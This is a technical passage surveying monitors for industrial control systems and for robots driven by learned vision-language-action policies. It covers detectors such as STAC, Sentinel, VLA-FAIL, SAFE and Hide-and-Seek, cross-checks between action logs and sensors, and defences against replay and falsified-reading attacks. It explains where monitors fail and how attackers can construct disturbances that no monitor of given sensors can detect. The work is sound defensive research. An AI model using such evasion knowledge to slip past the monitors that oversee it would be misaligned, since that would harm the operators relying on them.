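Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, compared several ways of learning from healthy data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. After training, it rebuilds healthy records well and unusual ones badly, and the difference between the original and rebuilt records serves as the residual. A convolutional network predicts the next values from a stretch of earlier ones.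 Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, finds which measurements rise and fall together and rebuilds each record from those patterns alone. The best version of PCA worked on seven records at a time.

| Method | Attack records flagged | Flagged records that were attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 80% | 89% | 0.844 |
| Convolutional network | 79% | 97% | 0.871 |
| PCA on seven records at a time | 84% | 92% | 0.879 |

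PCA, the simplest method, did as well as the neural networks and trains much faster. It can learn only linear relationships, but Kravchik and Shabtai think that many of the relationships in SWaT are close to linear. On WADI, a larger testbed for water distribution, the same kind of PCA reached an F1 of only 0.68 at best.

These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test data to decide which sensors to leave out. Several sensors behaved differently in the test period than in training, and including them would have caused many false alarms. In a simulated water network, by contrast, all but one of the measurements stayed consistent. A monitor that works well in simulation may therefore do much worse on a plant whose sensors drift.

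Learned models can detect some attacks that a model of the water alone would miss. If an attacker opens a valve at the wrong time, the tank still fills as the physical model predicts, so the residual stays near zero. An autoencoder trained on valve states and water levels together can flag the attack because that valve isn't normally open when the tank is full.

Operators can learn less about the cause from the convolutional network's alarm, though. In the attack that overfilled SWaT's first tank, it flagged the valve, the inflow meter, the level sensor and a pump, although only the valve had been attacked and the others had reacted. The controllers respond within milliseconds, so the cause and its consequences can fall in the same one-second record. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest adding network data to find where the attack started, and an action log with precise times could do the same.

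They also tested whether attackers could hide false sensor readings from the networks. Starting from 18 of the SWaT attacks, they searched for altered readings that wouldn't raise an alarm, and concluded that an attacker could avoid detection only by giving up the intended physical effect. This is more encouraging than the overflowing reactor, but they worked only with recorded data and couldn't test the altered readings on the plant.

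Sequence models learn how measurements change over time. Li and colleagues use an autoencoder to compress 39 measurements from a simulated power grid, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict what comes next. A third network uses the residuals and the measurements to classify the grid's state as normal, an attack or an equipment fault, and to locate any attack or fault. The first two networks need only healthy data, but the third needs labelled examples of attacks and faults. For a real grid, most of those examples would have to come from simulation.

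Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025), reduce the need for local training data. Their developers train them in advance on many kinds of series, and the model can then forecast a new series from its recent values. A monitor can subtract the forecast from the reading, as with any other model. The danger is that the forecast adapts to the fault. If the robot has been doing 1.1 m/s for several seconds, the model will probably predict 1.1 m/s again, and the slip disappears from the residual. Kravchik and Shabtai found a similar weakness in their own networks. When they modelled each sensor separately, the network often relied on the recent past and caught mainly abrupt changes. Giving the model the commands as well, or making it forecast further ahead, should help. (Predicting camera images, as some monitors for robot policies do, takes much larger models.)

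### After wear, a new load or a software update

Each of these models describes the machine as it was when the model was built or trained. If the robot's wheels lose 2% of their diameter to wear, each turn of the wheels carries it 2% less far, and at a predicted 1.2 m/s it moves 0.024 m/s too slowly. This error is only half a standard deviation, but because it is constant, the CUSUM test raises a false alarm about every 2 minutes instead of every 3 hours.

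A heavy pallet causes a different error. If the loaded robot takes 1.5 seconds to reach full speed instead of 1, the shortfall grows by 0.04 m/s per sample, and the test raises an alarm half a second into every loaded trip. The monitor can avoid this by using the weight sensor in the forks to choose between a loaded and an unloaded model.

The effect of a software update depends on which commands the model uses. Suppose an update makes the robot accelerate more gently. A model that predicts motion from the target speed will be wrong, while one that predicts it from the electric current sent to the motors will still work, because the motors and the floor haven't changed. An update is more likely to make an autoencoder trained on the whole plant wrong, because it has learned the controller's behaviour along with the physics.

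| Model | What it needs | What an alarm explains | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations from the design | Design documents and measured noise | Which reading is off, by how much and in what direction | An engineer corrects the affected value, such as wheel size |
| Fitted equations | Minutes to hours of varied healthy driving | The same, if the coefficients have a physical meaning | Refit from a short drive |
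| Autoencoder or PCA | Days of healthy data from all normal conditions | Which group of sensors looks unusual | Retrain, since even a harmless new routine can raise alarms |
| Sequence model | The same, in the right order and at regular intervals | Which sensors departed from the forecast, and when | Retrain, especially if the timing of commands has changed |
| Foundation model | Recent readings, and preferably the commands | That a reading differs from the forecast | Often adapts by itself, but may adapt to a fault as well |

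Kravchik and Shabtai recommend checking regularly whether the measurements still have the same distribution as in training, and retraining the model if it has changed significantly. Automatic retraining is risky because the new data may contain a fault the monitor should catch. If a brake has been dragging slightly for a month, a model trained on that month's data will treat the drag as normal. A safer routine is to inspect the robot after each repair or update, drive it over a clean, dry floor, and refit the model to the data from that drive.

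## Monitoring robots driven by learned policies

A robot arm can move exactly as commanded and still put the wrong cup into a mixer, an error that checking its movements against a motion model can miss. This matters most for robots controlled by a policy, a learned model that chooses the robot's movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's own position readings and an instruction such as "put the yellow cup in the mixer", and output movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting the failures of such models, cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones.

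The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the policy then plans again from new images. One of the policies tested in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) planned 20 movements at a time, and the robot usually carried out 10 of them. A log of executed commands would contain only those 10.

A monitor can look for signs of failure in the planned movements, camera video, or the policy's internal features, which are the numbers the network computes between image and movement. It can also predict the robot's next readings with a second learned model and compare them with the real ones.

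### Erratic and calm failures

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two groups and presents a detector for each. In erratic failures, the policy's plans keep changing. For example, it may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until the robot hits it. In the other group, the plans are steady but wrong, so the robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. The monitor has to react quickly to erratic failures because the robot can knock things over, but it usually has more time with the other group.

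Sentinel detects erratic behaviour with a measure called STAC. Each time the policy plans, Sentinel samples between 32 and 256 action chunks instead of one. It compares them with the chunks from the previous planning step over the time that both sets cover. It uses many samples because two single chunks can differ harmlessly, for example when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

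To detect failures without erratic motion, Sentinel sends video at about one frame per second to a general-purpose vision-language model. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot can look like a stalled one. The model generates questions about the video, answers them, and then classifies the run as a failure or not. The team queried the model twice per run.

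The tests used two simulated tasks with a pair of mobile arms, closing a box and covering a box with a blanket, and one real task, pushing a chair under a table.

| Test | Failures flagged by movements | By video | By both | False alarms, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close box, erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Close box, calm failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Cover box, calm failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
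| Push chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The blanket task shows the division most clearly. With the box in an unfamiliar position, the robots steadily put the blanket in the wrong place, and STAC missed nearly all of these failures. Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel caught over 97% of failures overall, and 18% more than either detector alone. The real-robot test had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so its 100% result is a rough estimate. Combining the detectors also combines their false alarms. In the first test, STAC raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs, the video model in 9% and Sentinel in 13%.

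The results for video depended heavily on the model. On the blanket task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of the successful runs, so the table reports results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with several prompts combined. On the first box-closing test, Claude wrongly flagged 65% of the successful runs, and the table reports results from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o received only the latest image instead of video, it judged every successful box-closing run a failure, because it couldn't tell that the lids had been open before. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

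GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds to respond on average, and the warehouse robot would travel 17 metres in that time. On the chair task, STAC's alarms came 9.8 seconds into the run on average and the video model's came at 12.9 seconds. The team ran both detectors on recordings afterwards and timed each alarm by its position in the recording, so these times appear to leave out the response time. If it were included, the video model's alarm would have come after about 27 seconds. Newer, smaller models such as EMBGuard are much faster, at 0.72 seconds per image, but a single image was not enough for the box.

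### Disagreement between successive plans

VLA-FAIL includes a simpler measure than STAC, action chunk consistency, which needs only the one chunk that the robot uses. It compares the part of the old chunk that the robot didn't carry out with the start of the new chunk:

c = (1/D) Σ_d (1/n) Σ_i |p_i,d − q_i,d| / v_d

In this formula, p and q are the positions in the old and new chunks for the same moment, n is the number of moments that both chunks cover, and D is the number of directions, which is three for a robot's gripper. The divisor v_d is the distance between the lowest and highest positions in direction d in the new chunk, so a disagreement of 2 cm counts for more in a short, precise movement than in a long sweep. If the robot barely moves, the monitor uses a small minimum value for v_d, because dividing by almost zero would magnify noise.

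Suppose a learned policy drives the warehouse robot. Each chunk contains 20 positions along the aisle, a tenth of a second apart, and the robot moves through the first 10 before the policy plans again. For simplicity, the robot is supposed to move at 1.2 m/s from the start. After one second, the monitor compares the old and new plans for the next second.

| Situation | Old plan | New plan | c |
|---|---|---|---|
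| Normal drive | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 0 |
| Policy slows to 0.6 m/s for a person | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 1.26 to 1.80 m | 0.61 |
| Standing on oil, position from cameras | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 0.12 to 1.20 m | 1.11 |
| Standing on oil, position from wheels | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 1.32 to 2.40 m | 0 |

If the policy estimates the robot's position from camera images, the oil causes a large disagreement between successive plans, because the new plan starts from where the robot is standing. A log of executed speed commands would still show 1.2 m/s throughout. Planned movements provide more information than this log because the policy computes them from sensor input, but they can reflect only the input the policy uses. If the policy relies on wheel rotations, its plans agree perfectly while the robot stands still.

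Keeping the whole chunk takes little storage. Twenty positions with three four-byte coordinates each come to 240 bytes per plan.

A single disagreement can be harmless, as when the robot slows for a person. The monitor therefore smooths the score:

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 cₜ

Slowing once raises the smoothed score by only 0.06. If the alarm threshold were 0.5, the alarm would come after six comparisons, or six seconds, on the oil. Seligmann and colleagues found that good detection required strong smoothing, but they also give examples where it delayed the alarm.

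How well the measure works depends on how often the policy plans. If the robot carries out a whole chunk before planning again, the chunks don't overlap and the monitor has nothing to compare. If the policy plans too often, little has changed since the last plan. In a simulated pushing task, Agia and colleagues found that STAC flagged 95% of failures when the robot carried out eight movements between plans, but only 61% when it carried out two.

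Studies differ on whether the monitor needs many sampled chunks or only one. In the same pushing task, a measure that didn't compare whole distributions did worse than STAC because it raised more false alarms when the policy had several good options. Later studies favour using one chunk. Action chunk consistency beat STAC on nearly all of Seligmann and colleagues' real tasks, and in *SAFE*'s simulations a single-sample version of STAC did better on average than the original. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that sampling many chunks may count movements the robot was never going to make. They also found the sampling methods too slow to run on the robot, so they tested them on recordings.

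### Distance from familiar features

A policy can repeat the same failed grasp indefinitely with perfectly consistent plans. To catch such cases, VLA-FAIL also checks whether the policy's internal features look like those from its training data. It takes the features just before the network's last layer, 1,024 numbers for each movement in the chunk, and calculates a Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

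Here f is the list of features, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together. The chi-squared test for residuals uses the same formula. VLA-FAIL calculates d² separately for each movement in the chunk and takes the largest value.

An example with two features shows why Σ matters. Suppose they normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is 4.2. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, d² is 80, although each value on its own is no more unusual than before.

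The policies in the study start from random numbers and refine them step by step into movements. Different random numbers produce different features even when the camera image stays the same. VLA-FAIL therefore uses the same random numbers each time it calculates the features, so that changes in the features come from changes in what the robot senses.

The method needs the data used to train the policy for the task, but no failed runs. Processing these data took about an hour for one task. After that, the two VLA-FAIL measures together added 1 to 3 milliseconds to planning times of 77 and 136 milliseconds.

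A situation can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In Agia and colleagues' box-closing test, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors that compared camera-image features with those from earlier successful runs flagged all of these successes. VLA-FAIL uses features from much closer to the policy's output, which may reflect the choice of movement more than the appearance of the scene, but it could still flag situations that are unfamiliar but safe.

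### Six tasks on a real robot

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six tasks with a real robot arm:

- **Blocks:** stack one small block on another.
- **Drawer:** put all the red blocks in a drawer and close it.
- **Cups:** put one cup inside a larger one.
- **Kitchen:** move a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
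- **Stack T:** stand one T-shaped object on top of another.
- **Mixer:** put the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer.

The paper reports roughly 80 test runs per task, but its breakdown lists between 62 and 235 for each combination of task and policy. In about a quarter to a half of the runs, the setup differed from anything the policy had seen in training, for example with extra objects or new positions.

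Each score in the table summarises a monitor's performance across all alarm thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against sensitivity at each threshold. A score of 1 means that, at some threshold, the monitor catches every failure without a false alarm. Random alarms would get a score roughly equal to the proportion of runs that failed.

| Task | Policy | Runs that failed | Movements | Features | Both |
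|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | π0.5 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | X-VLA | 54% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 28% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | X-VLA | 29% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups | π0.5 | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| | X-VLA | 47% | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 53% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| | X-VLA | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
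| | X-VLA | 79% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 36% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| | X-VLA | 66% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

How impressive a score is depends on the share of runs that failed, because that share affects what random alarms would score. Random alarms would score about 0.79 on Stack T with X-VLA and 0.29 on Drawer, so the 0.98 on Stack T is less impressive than the 0.90 on Drawer.

Monitoring movements worked best on Blocks and on Kitchen with π0.5. The researchers observed that this method works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move jerkily. Monitoring features tended to work better when the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. The policy matters as well as the task, since features separated the Kitchen runs perfectly with X-VLA but scored only 0.62 with π0.5. The 0.62 is uncertain (95% confidence interval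 0.41 to 0.82) because the result depended on the random seed.

Averaged over the twelve rows, movements alone score 0.89, features alone 0.82 and both together 0.86. The combination is nevertheless more useful in a working monitor, which needs a threshold for raising alarms. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs, movements flagged 82% of the Blocks failures with π0.5, while features flagged 3%. On Drawer with X-VLA, movements flagged 40% of the failures and features 96%. The combination raises an alarm when either measure does, so it matched the better one in both cases, at a precision of about 90%. It missed two thirds of the Mixer failures with π0.5, although every alarm it raised there was correct.

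(The researchers tuned the settings for action chunk consistency on the Cups task, so its scores there may be slightly too high.)

In a larger test with about 9,600 simulated runs per policy, movements alone again separated failures from successes slightly better than the combination, with average scores of 0.96 against 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.75 against 0.72 for π0.5. Both measures can miss a failure when the features and plans look normal, such as when a robot stops confidently or does not follow its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a video model to catch these failures, as Sentinel does.

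### Learning from failed runs

VLA-FAIL and Sentinel learn only what normal runs look like. If engineers also have recordings of failures, they can train a monitor to recognise failures directly. *SAFE* trains such a monitor on the policy's internal features. In the paper's plots of these features from ten simulated tasks, those from failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task, so a monitor that recognises this region might also work on tasks with no recordings.

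The monitor is a small network with one or two layers that reads the features at each planning step and outputs a failure score. Its training data needs a label for each run as a success or a failure, but not the time at which a run went wrong. The researchers kept some tasks out of training and measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one.

On familiar tasks, *SAFE* ranked such pairs correctly about 81% of the time, and a Mahalanobis distance 80%. On new tasks, *SAFE* fell to 78% and the distance to 67%. These are averages over four combinations of policy and simulator. For one policy, STAC did better on new tasks, with 85% compared to 80% for this version of *SAFE*.

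*SAFE* is trained with every moment of a failed run labeled as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that most of these moments are normal. For example, a robot putting a carrot in a bowl may pick it up correctly and fail only when it lets go, but the training labels mark the grasp as a failure too.

The Hide-and-Seek method uses the same whole-run labels but trains the network with two different requirements. First, the highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Second, within each failed run, the method finds the sharpest rise in the score, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it.

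Suppose the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. These scores meet the first requirement for any margin up to 0.5. The sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.8, so the failure starts at the third step. The average score rises from 0.15 before that step to 0.75 from that step on. The early steps can keep their low scores, whereas *SAFE*'s training would raise those scores.

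Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek with three policies in two simulators and on a real robot arm. They report that its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method that trains on labelled runs. They also report that Hide-and-Seek was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and more than 2,000 times as fast.

The main drawback of both methods is that they need examples of failures. A simulator can produce these without damage, but a warehouse would have to let its robot drop real pallets or wait for accidents. Both methods also need access to the policy's internal features, which a company that buys a closed policy from a supplier may not have.

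### Predicting the robot's own readings

A learned model can also predict the robot's next sensor readings, which extends the residual test to robots whose motion is hard to describe with equations. RAPT, a model designed for walking humanoid robots, uses past readings and movements to predict the robot's next readings of its own body. Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to their robot arm, where it used the gripper's position, whether the gripper was open, and the previous movements.

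| Task | Policy | RAPT | VLA-FAIL, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| | X-VLA | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| | X-VLA | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| | X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| | X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.97 |

RAPT did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons and much worse on Kitchen with X-VLA. It doesn't need the policy's plans or features, so it also works with closed policies. But it predicts only the arm's own readings, so it can miss errors that don't disturb the arm's motion, such as putting the wrong cup in the mixer.

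A model that predicts camera images could in principle detect the wrong cup. Seligmann and colleagues consider this approach computationally demanding and noisy, since much of an image can change for reasons unrelated to the task. The monitor would also need a prediction of the correct outcome. If the model predicts only the result of the robot's movements, the predicted image will show the wrong cup in the mixer, and the real image will match it.

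### Recognising a failure and predicting one

Most of these scores measure how well a monitor separates failed runs from successful ones, which is easier than warning before a failure. An alarm in the last second of a failed run can count as a correct detection. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

Similarly, in a simulated run from *SAFE*, the policy's features move into the failure region when the robot drops a pot. A monitor could use this change to stop the robot from carrying on without the pot, but not to prevent the drop. Park and colleagues report that their alarms come close to the time when people judged the failure to have begun. Comparing these times is a stricter test than labelling whole runs, but an alarm raised when a failure begins still doesn't predict it.

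A monitor can also score well and still raise its alarm late. In the simulated tests with X-VLA, STAC separated failed runs from successful ones almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 to the 0.94 of VLA-FAIL's combination. But STAC did worse on a measure that combines precision with delay, where lower is better, scoring 0.31 to the combination's 0.18.

If recording stops as soon as the robot succeeds, failed runs last longer, and a monitor can score well just by measuring time, without detecting anything wrong. Seligmann and colleagues avoided this by recording every run to its time limit. In Agia and colleagues' setup, a run could end early once the task was complete. STAC's total only grows during a run, so some of its success there may come from failed runs being longer.

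| Monitor | Needs failed runs | Needs from the policy | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | Many sampled plans at each step | Once disagreement has built up over the run |
| Video model | No | Nothing | Once the lack of progress is visible, plus the response time |
| Action chunk consistency | No | The full plan at each step | After several inconsistent plans |
| Feature distance | No, but needs the policy's training data | Internal features | Often earlier than action chunk consistency, at the first unfamiliar features |
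| *SAFE* | Yes | Internal features | Once the features resemble those of failed runs |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Internal features | Close to the start of the failure |
| RAPT | No | The executed movements | Once the robot's readings depart from the prediction |

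## Checking the log and the sensors against each other

Suppose the warehouse robot drives to pallet 7 at 1.2 m/s, picks it up and brings it back, and every reading agrees with the motion model. The physical data confirm that the trip went as commanded, but not that anyone authorised it, because the robot moves the same way whoever sends the command. Evidence of who sent the command and whether it was approved has to come from the action log.

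Some security problems also leave no physical trace. If someone copies the warehouse map to an outside computer, the only evidence is a file access and a network transfer. Software altered to misbehave on a certain date drives the robot normally until then, although the log may contain an update that nobody released. Physical data also don't show why a robot did something. A robot that stops in mid-aisle produces the same readings whether the dispatcher cancelled the order or a software fault stopped the drive.

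Investigators may need records from several devices to determine who gave a command. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes a runaway drone whose flight controller recorded constant throttle inputs, although the pilot had made none. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) describes investigating such a case by checking first whether the pilot gave the command, then whether the remote control malfunctioned, and then the drone's own components. An investigator can rule out the remote control only if it keeps its own record of what it sent.

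### Four combinations

A monitor that reads both the log and the physical data can sort every run into one of four cells.

| | Physical data normal | Physical data abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| **Log normal** | Healthy run, or a problem that neither source shows | Oil on the floor, dragging brake, dropped pallet, faulty sensor |
| **Log abnormal** | Unapproved trip, copied files, missing log entries | Blocked aisle, collision, failing computer, attack |

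The robot on the oil has a normal log and abnormal physical data. The wheel and laser readings conflict, so the next step is to check a source that depends on neither, such as the warehouse's ceiling camera. If the camera shows the robot standing still, the problem is in the floor or the drive. If it shows the robot moving, the laser is wrong. The monitor should stop the robot before the cause is known, because a floor or drive problem makes its position estimate unreliable, and a laser fault makes its estimate of clearance from obstacles unreliable.

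When a robot makes a trip across a clear floor with no approval in the log, the log is abnormal but the physical data are normal. Staff can then check the dispatcher's own system to see whether the trip was approved and the log lost the record. The robot is in no immediate danger of hitting anything, so it can pull into the next parking bay instead of braking hard. Staff can block further commands from the same sender until they find the approval.

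When the log and the sensor data are both abnormal, the order of events helps to separate cause from effect. If the laser detects an obstacle and the log records a retry half a second later, the obstacle probably caused the retry. If the log records a higher speed limit and the robot then speeds up, the command probably caused the change in speed. In either case, the robot should stop and save both records, since restarting it may overwrite them.

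Most runs with a normal log and normal physical data are healthy, but the exceptions will not trigger an alarm. Staff therefore need to run scheduled checks, such as comparing the robot's programs with the released versions or checking a random sample of trips against the ceiling camera. If one trip in 10,000 hides a problem and staff check 100 trips a week, they will find one about every two years. Scheduled checks work much better for problems that persist. An altered program stays on the robot, so the first comparison after the change can find it.

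### When the sensor data are wrong

A residual test can't detect some sensor errors. Suppose the laser always reads 10 cm too long. At a true clearance of 0.85 m it reports 0.95 m, the robot's full stopping distance at 1.2 m/s, so the clearance rule passes even though half of the 20 cm margin is gone. Comparing wheel speed with laser speed won't reveal this bias, because it cancels when the monitor subtracts one distance from the next. The monitor can detect it by checking the laser's reading while the robot is parked at a charging dock a known distance from the wall.

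The dock also helps detect drift. If the laser's error grows by 1 mm a day, its 1 cm of noise will hide the change in any single reading. Averaging 100 readings at the dock reduces the noise to about 1 mm, and the trend becomes visible within a week.

A blocked camera is dangerous because a covered lens and an empty aisle both produce "no person detected". The monitor therefore has to check the picture itself, for example by looking for rack markings that should be in view. A frozen picture is easy to spot unless the robot is standing still. Sensor noise can help in that case. If a working laser has a random error of 1 cm and reports whole centimetres, a parked robot has at most about a one in 200 million chance of getting 20 identical readings in a row, so such a run almost certainly means that the data have stopped updating.

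Comparing the map with the current laser scan can show whether the map is out of date. If the laser measures 6 m in a direction where the map has a rack at 4 m, and the rest of the scan fits the map, someone has probably moved the rack. If none of the scan fits the map, the robot is probably not where its software estimates it to be.

None of these checks is independent if the controller and the monitor rely on the same sensor. Suppose both read a laser that misses a low pallet on one approach in 1,000. Each time it does, the controller drives on and the monitor approves. If they used two sensors that each missed one in 1,000 independently, both would fail only once in a million approaches. Real sensors fall somewhere between these two cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as dust in the air, both will miss the pallet about once in 10,000 approaches, 100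 times as often as independent sensors would.

Redundancy, or having several sensors measure the same quantity, therefore works best when the sensors have different weaknesses. With three identical lasers, two can outvote one that has a broken part, but dust will affect all three. An ultrasonic sensor or a camera is less likely to fail for the same reason at the same time. The outvoted sensor may still be working properly. On the oil, the laser and the ceiling camera outvote the wheel sensor, even though it is measuring the wheels correctly.

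### Falsified readings

Attackers can falsify sensor data as well as commands, and they can sometimes do so without network access by interfering with the sensor itself. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) cites an attack on drones in which sound disturbed the gyroscope. Ahmed and Zhou warn that a monitor of network traffic may miss such interference, because the sensor sends the false reading as it would any other.

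A replay attack hides physical changes by replaying recorded sensor readings. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the worm made the centrifuges spin abnormally fast until they tore themselves apart. It replayed sensor values it had recorded at the plant so that alarm programs and control room staff would not notice the attack. An earlier worm, Slammer, disabled the safety monitoring systems at a nuclear plant in 2003, but staff have a chance of noticing when a monitor goes blank.

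A sensor outside the control network is the most direct defence against a replay. For a centrifuge, this could be a vibration sensor with its own cable and display. The warehouse's ceiling camera does the same job for the robot, provided an intruder on the robot's network can't reach it.

### Disturbances that no monitor can detect

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that better analysis can't always make up for missing measurements. In a linear system, a disturbance is undetectable if a healthy run from some starting state would produce exactly the same readings. This condition applies the identical-log test to sensors and covers faults as well as attacks.

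Suppose the monitor's only measurement is the laser distance to the end wall, and ignore the noise. The distance x and the reading y follow

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.12 − a

yₜ = xₜ + bₜ

where a is extra movement that nobody commanded and b is an error in the reading, both in metres. In a healthy run, both are zero. Now let the robot move an extra 3 cm per sample, which means that it is driving at 1.5 m/s, and let the error in the reading grow by 3 cm per sample.

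| Sample | Healthy run: distance and reading | Disturbed run: true distance | Disturbed run: error added | Disturbed run: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 m | 20.00 m | 0.00 m | 20.00 m |
| 1 | 19.88 m | 19.85 m | 0.03 m | 19.88 m |
| 2 | 19.76 m | 19.70 m | 0.06 m | 19.76 m |
| 3 | 19.64 m | 19.55 m | 0.09 m | 19.64 m |

The readings are identical, so any monitor of these readings gives the same verdict on both runs. After ten seconds, the disturbed robot is 3 m closer to the wall than its readings indicate. A wheel sensor that the attacker can't alter would expose the deception, because it would measure 1.5 m/s.

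The constant laser bias is an even simpler case. If the robot's starting position is unknown, a laser that always reads 10 cm too long gives the same readings as a working laser on a robot that started 10 cm further back.

The theorems imply that when several sensors measure the same distance, errors can be undetectable only if all the sensors have the same error. They also imply that identifying which k sensors are wrong requires at least 2k + 1 sensors in total. Two lasers are therefore enough to detect that one is wrong, three are enough to identify which one, and five are enough to identify two wrong lasers.

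Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that a monitor examining each moment separately can't detect any disturbance of the motion itself, such as the slip on the oil. To detect one, a monitor needs a model of how the readings should change over time.

The attacker in these proofs knows the whole system and its state at every moment, which few real intruders would. But real sensor readings are noisy, so a disturbance that is detectable in theory may still stay below a monitor's alarm threshold.

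### Varying the commands on purpose

In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli compares replaying recorded sensor readings to burglars looping a security video. Recorded readings don't change in response to new commands, and he and Yilin Mo used this to design a defence, often called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random variation to its commands, and the monitor checks that the same variation appears in the readings. In the seminar, Sinopoli reports that the method can reach any desired probability of detection at a fixed false alarm rate, but with slower detection or poorer control.

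The controller could vary the robot's speed command by randomly adding or subtracting 0.05 m/s at every sample. Assume the robot follows each variation within a tenth of a second and its floor-facing radar has a typical error of 0.05 m/s. The monitor multiplies each variation by the measured deviation from 1.2 m/s and averages the results. The average settles near 0.05², or 0.0025, if the readings are live, and near zero if they are recorded, because the old deviations are unrelated to the new variations.

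If the monitor raises an alarm when the average is below half the expected value, a test of 25 samples detects about 96% of replays. It gives a false alarm in 0.6% of tests, or about nine an hour during continuous driving. A test of 100 samples would miss about one replay in 5,000 and raise a false alarm about once in 10,000 hours. But this test takes ten seconds, during which the robot travels 12 m.

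On every trip, each variation shifts even a healthy robot by 5 mm. Over an eleven-second drive, these random shifts typically add up to about 5 cm unless the robot corrects them. That is a fifth of the error that Nav2's example settings allow at the destination. Halving the size of each variation would halve the shift, but the test would then need 40 seconds for the same false alarm rate, which is longer than the trip.

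Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, optimise the probability of detection for a given loss of control performance, and support the method with simulations. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) also chooses the signal by balancing detection against control performance. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) generates the variation by feeding back the system's own state after a time delay. In one example, this method and the usual random signal had comparable detection rates for replays and comparable losses of performance.

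Varying the commands doesn't remove the theoretical limit. In the disturbed run above, the attacker adds a correction to the live reading instead of replacing it, so the reading still contains the variation and passes the test. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this holds for any signal added to a linear system, and conclude that a replay isn't the worst attack. Varying the commands is still useful against intruders with less knowledge or access. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues propose active tests because a monitor that only observes can fail against an attacker who knows the system's model.

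Another approach is to check how the equipment responds to a command. A motorised valve takes a certain time to open, and the flow takes a certain time to respond. *Time Constant* (2024) combines the two responses into a fingerprint that is hard to copy, and uses it to detect attacks, including replays and false commands, in real time at a working water-treatment testbed.

### Attack or fault?

A mismatch between the log and the sensors doesn't show whether anyone caused it deliberately. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers, and 18 had no method for telling attacks from faults. In the paper's example from a water testbed, a statistical detector can't distinguish pressure readings during a deliberate leak from those during a similar fault.

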